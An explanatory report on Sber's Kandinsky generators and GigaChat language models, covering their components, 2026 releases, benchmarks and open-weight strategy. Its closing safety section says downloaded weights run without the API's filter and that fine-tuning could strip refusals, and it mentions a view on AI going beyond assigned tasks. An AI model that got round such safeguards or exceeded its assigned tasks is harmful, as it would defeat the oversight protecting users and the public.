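| Part | Model | Developer |
|---|---|---|
| Main text encoder | Qwen2.5-VL | Alibaba, China |
| Second text encoder | CLIP | OpenAI, United States |
| Image autoencoder | FLUX.1-dev VAE | Black Forest Labs, Germany |
| Video autoencoder | HunyuanVideo VAE | Tencent, China |
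| Diffusion transformer | Kandinsky 5.0 | Sber |

Based on the component sizes that immers.cloud lists, the foreign parts make up about a third of the parameters in Video Pro and about four-fifths in Video Lite, which uses the same encoders with a much smaller diffusion model. Much of the preparation also relied on foreign models. Chinese models generated most of the captions, and the reward model started as a copy of Qwen2.5-VL.

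Whether Kandinsky is a Russian model therefore depends on the part in question. Sber designed the network that produces the picture, chose its training data and trained it. Alibaba's model handles most of the prompt interpretation. Sber holds copies of all the foreign weights, so their developers cannot take them back. However, Sber's MIT licence covers only Sber's own work, so a company building a product on Kandinsky must also check the terms for each of the other parts.

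Sber has been working on replacements for the autoencoders. By December 2025 it had released its own image and video autoencoders under the MIT licence, as Kandinsky Lab's *KVAE 1.0* shows, but the main Kandinsky video model still did not use them ten months later.

### Russian subjects and Cyrillic lettering

Sber increased the Russian material in its training data from 200,000 pictures for Kandinsky 3.0 to 768,555 pictures and 229,504 video scenes for Kandinsky 5.0. The subjects include Russian history, faith, nature, architecture and well-known people. Annotators chose this material by hand and described it in Russian. A program then translated the descriptions into English, with special handling for proper names. Human-written captions matter here because a foreign captioning model may not recognise a Russian actor or a regional costume.

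There is much less evidence on results. On the project page, also called *Kandinsky 5.0*, Letunovskiy, Kovaleva and colleagues (2025) claim that Video Lite understands Russian concepts better than any other open model. The comparisons with Wan and Veo cannot support this claim, because they used MovieGen, a general set of prompts from Meta. RusCode, the benchmark of Russian cultural knowledge on which Kandinsky 3.1 did well, appeared before Kandinsky 5.0, so its original results do not cover the newer models. The extra data makes an improvement plausible, but it does not show how large the improvement is or whether Kandinsky is still ahead of foreign rivals.

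Lettering is harder to judge. Immers.cloud says the Kandinsky 5.0 models can write in both Cyrillic and Latin script. Parts of the training worked against this, because the filters removed pictures with a lot of text, and the model that wrote the English captions read Cyrillic so badly that the engineers deleted every sentence containing it. A different model added Russian captions, but only to pictures above a certain size. During fine-tuning, annotators checked that the letters in pictures were legible and undistorted. The engineers found that averaging the themed copies of the model improved lettering, but they gave no error rate for Russian words.

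### Kandinsky 6.0 adds sound

*Kandinsky 6.0 Video* (6 October 2026) describes two models, Lite (3 billion parameters) and Pro (29 billion), that generate five-second clips with speech, music and background noise. Sber published the code and the weights of both models under the MIT licence.

Each model consists of two diffusion transformers that run in parallel, one for video and one for audio. In Pro, the video transformer has 19 billion parameters and starts from a saved version of Kandinsky 5.0 Video Pro. The audio transformer has 5 billion, and Sber trained it from scratch on 40 million soundtracks. Another 5 billion parameters connect the two. In every block of the network, each transformer uses the other's current state, so that sounds match the action and lips move with the words.

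The engineers then trained both halves together on 7 million clips with sound. They kept clips showing people only if an automatic check scored the match between lips and speech at least 3 out of 5. They also added different amounts of noise to the sound and the picture, so the model sometimes had a fairly clear soundtrack and a very noisy picture, or the reverse, and had to use one to reconstruct the other.

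When Sber had people compare the models, Pro clearly beat Kandinsky 5.0 Video Pro. It also produced better speech than LTX 2.5, an open model, and Seedance 2.0, from the Chinese company ByteDance. The engineers describe it as competitive with the leading models overall, a more modest claim than they made for Kandinsky 5.0.

VSE42.RU's *Пользователи ГигаЧата теперь могут создавать видео со звуком* (2026), an advertisement for Sberbank on a regional news site, calls Kandinsky the first Russian neural network to create video with synchronised sound. The model still uses foreign text encoders, Qwen2.5-VL and CLIP, and Tencent's video autoencoder. Its audio autoencoder, MMAudio, also comes from outside Sber. Only the upscaler, a separate model that raises the finished clip to Full HD, uses Sber's own K-VAE.

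The collection of Russian material grew again to 1.2 million pictures and 530,000 video scenes. Training used their Russian captions half the time and their English captions the other half. In GigaChat, according to VSE42.RU, Kandinsky also searches for reference pictures when it lacks information about what something looks like. This search is not part of the weights, so a developer who downloads them would probably have to build one separately. A good picture of a Russian celebrity in GigaChat therefore does not prove that the published model can reproduce the face on its own.

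### The releases of 2026

Kandinsky 6.0 was one of several releases in the second half of 2026.

| Date | Model | Where it can be used | Public weights | Licence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 August | WM 1.0, video for training robots | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed |
| October | 6.0 Video | GigaChat, own equipment | Yes | MIT |
| 3 November | Avatar 1.0, talking figures | Own equipment | Yes, according to press reports | Unconfirmed |
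| 26 November | 6.5 Video and 6.5 Image | GigaChat | None announced | – |
| 26 November | SR 2.0, upscalers | GigaChat, own equipment | Yes, according to Sber | Unconfirmed |
| 30 November | KVAE 3.0, autoencoders | Own equipment | Yes, according to Sber | Unconfirmed |
| 2 December | WM 1.5, driving simulation | Own equipment | Yes | MIT |

WM stands for world model, a model that predicts how a scene will develop. Sber made WM 1.0 by training Kandinsky 5.0 Video Lite further on recordings from robots, self-driving vehicles and industrial processes, the Russian technology outlet CNews reported. WM 1.5 generates the view from a car's camera and changes it in response to the steering wheel, accelerator and brake. Developers can use it to test self-driving software in situations too rare or dangerous to film, according to CNews' *Сбербанк выпустил открытую модель мира Kandinsky WM 1.5* (2026).

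Avatar 1.0 turns a photograph and a sound recording into a video, up to a minute long, of a person or cartoon character speaking, according to Monakhova's *Сбер открыл доступ к нейросети Kandinsky Avatar 1.0*. KVAE 3.0 is for developers who train their own generators. Its audio part handles stereo at 48 kHz, the standard in film production, according to CNews' *Разработчикам открыли новые инструменты для создания нейросетей с генерацией видео и звука* (2026). Developers could use it to replace at least some of the foreign autoencoders that Kandinsky 6.0 still relies on.

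Sber presented Kandinsky 6.5 at AI Journey, according to CNews' *«Сбер» представил новое поколение моделей Kandinsky 6.5 для создания изображений и видео* (2026). The video model combines people, objects and places from several photographs in one clip, lets the user set the first and last frames, and makes clips of up to ten seconds. Dinkelaker (2026), in an advertisement for Sberbank with the same title, adds that the image model keeps a person's face recognisable across pictures, has improved at headlines and can make simple infographics. The advertisement gives no test results for any of this. It also claims that the SR 2.0 upscalers beat their competitors in internal comparisons, but includes no figures.

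Both 6.5 models were available in GigaChat at launch, but Sber offered only the upscalers as open models. The upscalers enlarge and sharpen existing pictures and videos but cannot generate a scene from a prompt. For Kandinsky 6.0, Sber had advertised the MIT licence and the GigaChat service together. The lack of a similar offer for 6.5 suggests that Sber was keeping those weights to itself, at least at first, though a separate or later release is possible. Until such a release, Kandinsky 6.0 is the newest general video generator from Sber that outsiders can count on running themselves.

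## Why Sber publishes its models, according to Gref and other executives

Sber published GigaChat 4, its largest language model, under the MIT licence on 26 November 2026. On the same day it presented Kandinsky 6.5, but did not offer the weights of the generators. CNews' *Сбербанк представил GigaChat 4* (2026) cites Sber's representatives as saying that GigaChat 4 can work for hours at a time, planning a task, carrying it out, checking the result and correcting its mistakes. Until a year earlier, Sber had published only small GigaChat models and kept the strongest ones to itself. Gref seems to have said little in public about the change. Most of the stated reasons come from Anton Frolov, the senior vice-president in charge of generative AI, and Alexander Vedyakhin, Gref's first deputy.

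### The GigaChat releases

The published GigaChat models are mixtures of experts. In an ordinary language model, every parameter takes part in the computation for every token. In a mixture of experts, most layers contain many small networks, called experts, and a router that scores them for the current token and uses only the best few. In GigaChat 4, the router picks 8 of 256 experts, and one more expert, E₀, always takes part. If x is the list of numbers that represents the token at that point, the layer computes

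y = E₀(x) + Σ gᵢ(x) · Eᵢ(x),

where the sum covers the eight chosen experts and gᵢ(x) is the share that the router assigns to each.

GigaChat 4 therefore uses only about 41 billion of its 708 billion parameters per token. This reduces computation but not memory use, because the next token may need different experts. Sber suggests a set-up of two servers with eight Nvidia H100 processors each, according to Antipov (2026) in *Сбер выпустил ИИ-монстра с 708 млрд параметров. Забрать его может любой*.

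| Published | Model | Parameters | Used per token | Licence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| By July 2025 | GigaChat-20B-A3B | 20 billion | 3.3 billion | MIT |
| November 2025 | GigaChat 3 Ultra Preview | 702 billion | 36 billion | MIT |
| November 2025 | GigaChat 3 Lightning | 10 billion | 1.8 billion | MIT |
| By July 2026 | GigaChat 3.1 Ultra | 702 billion | – | MIT |
| July 2026 | GigaChat 3.5 Ultra | 432 billion | 28 billion | "Open source", according to Sber |
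| November 2026 | GigaChat 4 | 708 billion | 41 billion | MIT |
| November 2026 | GigaChat 4 37B | 37 billion | 4 billion | Non-commercial |

The GigaChat team's *GigaChat Family* (2025) introduced an open 20-billion-parameter model in three versions: one that only continues text, one that follows instructions, and one trained further on pairs of better and worse answers. The stronger Lite, Pro and MAX models stayed proprietary. On HumanEval, a programming test, the highest-scoring open version scored 0.378 and GigaChat 2 MAX scored 0.871. Jack Clark, a co-founder of the American AI company Anthropic, wrote in *Import AI 417* that the size of the gap was suspicious. But Alibaba's small open model Qwen 2.5 scored 0.854 in the same comparison, so 0.871 is plausible for a large model, and the open GigaChat's low score is the stranger result. The GigaChat team conceded that outsiders could not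 reproduce the proprietary models' results.

That changed in November 2025, when Sber published a flagship, GigaChat 3 Ultra Preview, along with the compact Lightning model, the Kandinsky 5.0 family and GigaAM-v3, a speech-recognition model trained on 700,000 hours of audio. *GigaChat 3 Ultra & Lightning*, by salute-developers on Sber's GitHub account, lists a score of 0.683 for Ultra Preview on MERA, the Russian benchmark, compared with 0.663 for GigaChat 2 Max. It also includes commands for rerunning some of the tests.

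The preview was worse at conversation than the closed GigaChat 2 Max. *GigaChat 3.1 Ultra*, the documentation for the next version, reports average scores from four tests that compare answers side by side. The preview scored 43.6 and GigaChat 2 Max scored 59.1. Version 3.1 scored 81.6, ahead of the 74.4 scored by an early-2025 version of DeepSeek V3, a Chinese open model.

GigaChat 3.5 Ultra introduced a new architecture. Ordinary attention stores numbers for every earlier token, so memory fills up on long texts. According to *GigaChat 3.5 Ultra*, Sber replaced ordinary attention in some layers with linear attention, which keeps a fixed-size summary and updates it with each token. The model needs about a quarter as much attention memory per token as version 3.1. GigaChat 4 has 48 linear layers and 16 that look up only the most relevant earlier passages (Faisal, 2026, *Russia's Sber Releases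 GigaChat 4*). It can take in just over a million tokens at once, about 500 times as many as ruGPT-3.

GigaChat 4 solved 80.9 per cent of the tasks on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real faults in software projects. Sber's November report gives 64.7 per cent for version 3.5, but its July documentation gave 42.6. The two figures may come from different set-ups, because the July one is for a version that answers without extended reasoning, and the software through which a model edits the code also affects the result. On other tests GigaChat 4 is well behind. It scored 23.9 per cent on HLE, a set of very hard academic questions, against 43.4 for DeepSeek 4.1, and 35.4 per cent on the long programming tasks of DeepSWE, against 74.3 for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. Псковское агентство информации's *Сбер представил GigaChat 4* (2026) counts it among the best open models in the world, but Faisal points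 out that Sber's comparison omits the strongest open rivals, such as Kimi K3 and Qwen 3.8.

### What Gref has said

Gref made his best-known remark on openness when Sber announced GigaChat in April 2023. In Russian Search News's English version, he called the chatbot "unique in its open architecture" and contrasted it with foreign rivals that follow "the Closed AI course", an apparent dig at OpenAI. Little of GigaChat was open that day, since testers had to join a closed Telegram channel and Sber had not yet published ruGPT-3.5. Gref may have been referring to GigaChat's design, which combined several networks, including Kandinsky 2.1. He also recommended the chatbot to students and researchers for serious scientific work.

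Vladimir Putin made the case for Russian models at AI Journey in December 2024. He argued that the people who build AI systems put their own values, language and history into them, so Russia needs its own technology to keep its "worldview sovereignty", according to the transcript in President of Russia's *AI Journey international conference* (2024). Gref opened the discussion that followed by thanking Putin for his support, then turned to uses of AI in cities, government, schools and medicine.

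At GigaConf 2026, an annual technology conference, Gref said that Russian models were about six months behind Chinese ones and that he feared the lag would persist, according to Говорит Москва's *Герман Греф заявил об отставании российских нейросетей от китайских моделей ИИ* (2026). He said the winners are those who can run many experiments in parallel, which takes a lot of computing capacity. Maxim Oreshkin, deputy head of Putin's administration, replied that how people use a model matters far more than further gains in its size and quality.

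At AI Journey on 26 November, Gref said that AI had progressed two to three times as fast in 2026 as before and had moved from the virtual world into the real one, according to РИА Новости's *Греф отметил прогресс в развитии ИИ в 2026 году* (2026). He also said that models had become 13 times cheaper during the year, which would make the technology accessible in business, government and everyday life. РИА Новости's *ИИ-модели подешевели в 13 раз, заявил Греф* (2026) does not explain how this figure was calculated. Cheap access differs from open weights because the provider can end it.

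### The lag and the shortage of chips

Sber's own scores fit Gref's estimate. In July 2026, GigaChat 3.5 Ultra averaged 60.1 across 15 tests, while DeepSeek V3.2, a Chinese model from December 2025, averaged 61.0. Ivan Oseledets, who heads the Russian AI institute AIRI, also puts the gap with China at a few months. In Sklyuev's interview *Иван Оселедец: Наука должна оставаться международной* (2026), published in a partner section of the newspaper Vedomosti, he is more hopeful than Gref and says Russia could catch up by the end of 2027. He estimates that China is about half a year behind the United States.

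Western sanctions block Russia's access to advanced chips. Bryanski and Fabrichnaya report in *Russia's Sberbank offers AI model to Global South states* (Reuters) that Gref discussed buying Chinese chips for GigaChat during Putin's visit to China in May 2026. Changing suppliers is difficult because, as Vedyakhin told them, the industry has standardised on CUDA, Nvidia's software for programming its chips, and any alternative would struggle to set a new standard.

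In the same interview, Vedyakhin said that models had reached "saturation" in their number of parameters and that the next step was compression. GigaChat 3.5 Ultra, released a month later, was about 40 per cent smaller than its predecessor, though GigaChat 4 is larger than either. The chip shortage also limits what Russian companies can do with the open weights, because running them requires the same scarce processors.

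### Frolov's argument from transparency

Frolov gave the fullest defence of open models in an interview with the state news service Vesti on 9 October 2026. He called transparency a vital principle and said Sber had made all its flagship models public, so that any engineer could study the architecture and confirm that the model is "fully Russian" (Feshchuk, 2026, *В Сбербанке оценили влияние политики открытости при создании ИИ-моделей*).

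Published weights let an engineer, among other things, count the layers and experts, rerun the benchmarks, and compare the results with those of foreign models. If Sber had fine-tuned a copy of DeepSeek, most of the weights would still closely resemble the original. This is an obvious suspicion, because the first open GigaChat came with program files named after DeepSeek, as ai-sage's *GigaChat-20B-A3B-instruct* shows, and Sber says that DeepSeek V3 inspired the design of GigaChat 3. According to AI-Radar, Sber says it trained the version 3.1 models from scratch on its own data and that they are not a DeepSeek fine-tune. With versions 3.5 and 4, Sber also published checkpoints saved during training, which give outsiders further evidence of how the models developed.

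The weights can support the claim that Sber trained the models in Russia, but they cannot show that the models are fully Russian, because they do not reveal the training data. Sber used about 5.5 trillion tokens of synthetic text for GigaChat 3, and its documentation does not name the models that generated it. An engineer cannot rule out from the weights that some of those models were foreign. The design is not entirely Russian either, since the attention layers in GigaChat 4 that look up earlier passages use a method from the Chinese company DeepSeek.

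The statement that all flagships are public holds for the main GigaChat models from November 2025 on, but the previous flagship, GigaChat 2 MAX, was proprietary. Version 3.5 used separate models for quick answers and extended reasoning, according to Faisal, and in July 2026 ai-sage's collection of published weights, *GigaChat 3.5*, listed only the quick model and its variants. GigaChat 4 combined both modes in a single set of published weights. Seven weeks after the interview, Sber withheld the Kandinsky 6.5 generators.

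The smaller GigaChat 4 has 37 billion parameters and runs on a single H100, so it would suit many companies that cannot afford 16 of them. But its licence allows individuals to use it only for non-commercial purposes such as research and hobbies, while the flagship is free for business use. Companies therefore may not freely build on the model they could most easily run, though Sber has not tied this to a commercial strategy.

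Vedyakhin's account allows for such choices. At the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in China in July 2026, he presented an approach that balances open-source and corporate models, according to Независимая газета's *Сбер: В ИИ Россия не выбирает между опенсорсом и корпоративными решениями* (2026). Sber's releases match this description better than Frolov's word "all".

### How much better the models are in Russian

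*GigaChat Family* gives a more practical reason for publishing the models: there were few good open models for Russian, and the developers wanted to support research and industrial use. However, the web text that made up most of the training data was 64 per cent English and 26 per cent Russian.

RUBQ, a test of factual questions in Russian, offers some evidence of a benefit. The scores are Sber's, out of 100.

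| GigaChat model | Score | Chinese rival | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20B-A3B, instruct 1.5 | 68.8 | Qwen 2.5 7B | 37.3 |
| 3 Lightning | 65.2 | Qwen3-4B | 31.7 |
| 3.5 Ultra | 81.0 | DeepSeek V3.2 | 78.3 |

The advantage was large among small models but almost disappeared among large ones, perhaps because a large model can store Russian facts even when Russian is not its main language. Even among small models, SmolLM3, a foreign model from Hugging Face, came close to Lightning with a score of 63.6. Lightning was well behind Qwen3-4B in mathematics and programming.

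In Sber's July results, GigaChat 3.5 Ultra has no clear lead over DeepSeek V3.2 in Russian conversation. It scored 69.5 to DeepSeek's 69.3 on one side-by-side test and 62.9 to 63.6 on another. On MERA it led by 67.3 to 61.7, although version 3.1 had scored 71.2.

MERA is not fully independent of Sber. Alena Fenogenova, the first author of the paper that introduced it, also coordinated the research for *GigaChat Family*. Clark still found MERA's results believable because in 2025 GigaChat 2 MAX ranked behind Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek and Gemini 1.5 Pro. A benchmark designed to favor Sber would presumably have ranked its model higher. Clark concluded that Russia would not be competitive at the frontier and would have trouble even among small open models.

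### Influence abroad

Frolov also described open source as a way to influence the foundations of AI worldwide. He compared building such a model to a nuclear or space programme, which only a handful of countries can afford. He had set out a more modest aim when version 3.5 launched, saying in a statement quoted by Mitchell that Sber wanted its models to become the foundation for products and research "far beyond Sber".

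Vedyakhin told Reuters in June 2026 that countries in Latin America, Africa, Asia and Oceania want "sovereign AI" but cannot afford to develop it. A model trained on local content would at first be "slower and not as smart as Anthropic, Grok, or DeepSeek", he said, but it would match the country's values. Open weights suit these potential customers because a government can run the model on its own machines and train it further on its own texts. They also address Kiselev's objection that no global corporation wants to give Russian state agencies access to its clients' data, since a company that runs GigaChat offline does not have to send Sber anything.

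China makes a similar offer with stronger models. Its open-source policy is helping it gain a foothold in the Global South, according to *Какой искусственный интеллект Китай подает миру* (Ведомости, 2026). Russia and China were also among 29 states that founded an organisation in 2026 for sharing open models and computing infrastructure, according to *Развитию «многополярного» ИИ поможет разделение труда* (Открытые системы, 2026).

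Sber's early training data contained little text in some of the languages that matter here. Portuguese made up 7.8 per cent of the web text for the 2025 models and Arabic 1.9 per cent, but Kazakh and Uzbek together made up less than 0.06 per cent. Sber has since added more languages, and a buyer could add its own, though it would need data, engineers and processors.

There is little sign so far of wide use abroad. Bryanski and Fabrichnaya mention no country that has adopted GigaChat. On Hugging Face, which normally counts downloads over the past month, the main version of 3.5 Ultra had 552 in the summer of 2026, a compressed version had about 1,130 and the training checkpoints had 8. ai-sage's *GigaChat3* (2025) earlier listed 595 downloads for Ultra Preview and about 4,030 for the much smaller Lightning. These figures do not show users' nationalities, and one download can serve a whole company.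 Still, hardly anyone was downloading the checkpoints, which would be especially useful for testing Frolov's claim about the models' origins.

Some outsiders have done substantial work on the weights. *GigaChat3.5 432B A28B NVFP4* is a version of 3.5 Ultra compressed to about four bits per parameter, with the routers and other sensitive parts kept at higher precision because errors there would ruin the output. In the United States, blocking sanctions on Sberbank hinder such projects. The MIT licence grants Sber's permission but cannot override sanctions law, and Faisal advises Americans to check the rules before downloading GigaChat 4.

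### Misuse and safety

*GigaChat Family* lists uses to which the research should not contribute, including censorship, disinformation and content that dehumanises people. The safeguard it describes is a "censorship filter" in the API, the online interface for sending requests to Sber's servers. Anyone who downloads the weights can run them without that filter. The list does not bind them either, because the MIT licence permits use "without restrictions", as the paper explains. GigaChat's developers also warn that web text may have introduced stereotypes, and they call for thorough evaluations.

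They published one set of relevant scores, from a part of MERA that tests whether a model can recognise harmless behaviour. The open model that only continues text scored 0.552, the two instruction-following versions scored 0.759 and 0.793, and the closed GigaChat 2 MAX scored 0.948, matching the human score. A later MERA entry by the GigaChat team reports 0.871 on the full test, which also covers honesty and helpfulness, and 0.879 on recognising hate speech. But a model can recognise a harmful answer and still write one on request. These tests do not measure how often a model refuses, or how easily someone could remove the refusals by fine-tuning, which open weights make possible.

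Documentation for the larger models covers safety in less detail. The GitHub page for GigaChat 3 and the Hugging Face page for 3.5 Ultra cover architecture, benchmarks and installation, but neither has a section on misuse or safety tests. The closest thing on the GitHub page is a recommendation to put a gateway between the model and outside services. Such precautions matter more for GigaChat 4, which can run code and use other programs for hours without supervision. Faisal's account of the GigaChat 4 technical report mentions coding scores and hardware but no safety tests.

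Gref does not appear to have spoken publicly about the risk that others might misuse Sber's open weights. On the day of Frolov's interview, Vesti ran a headline attributing to Sberbank, without naming a speaker, the view that Americans exaggerate how far AI goes beyond its assigned tasks. This view is about what a model might do on its own and doesn't address what people might do with a copy that Sber can no longer control.
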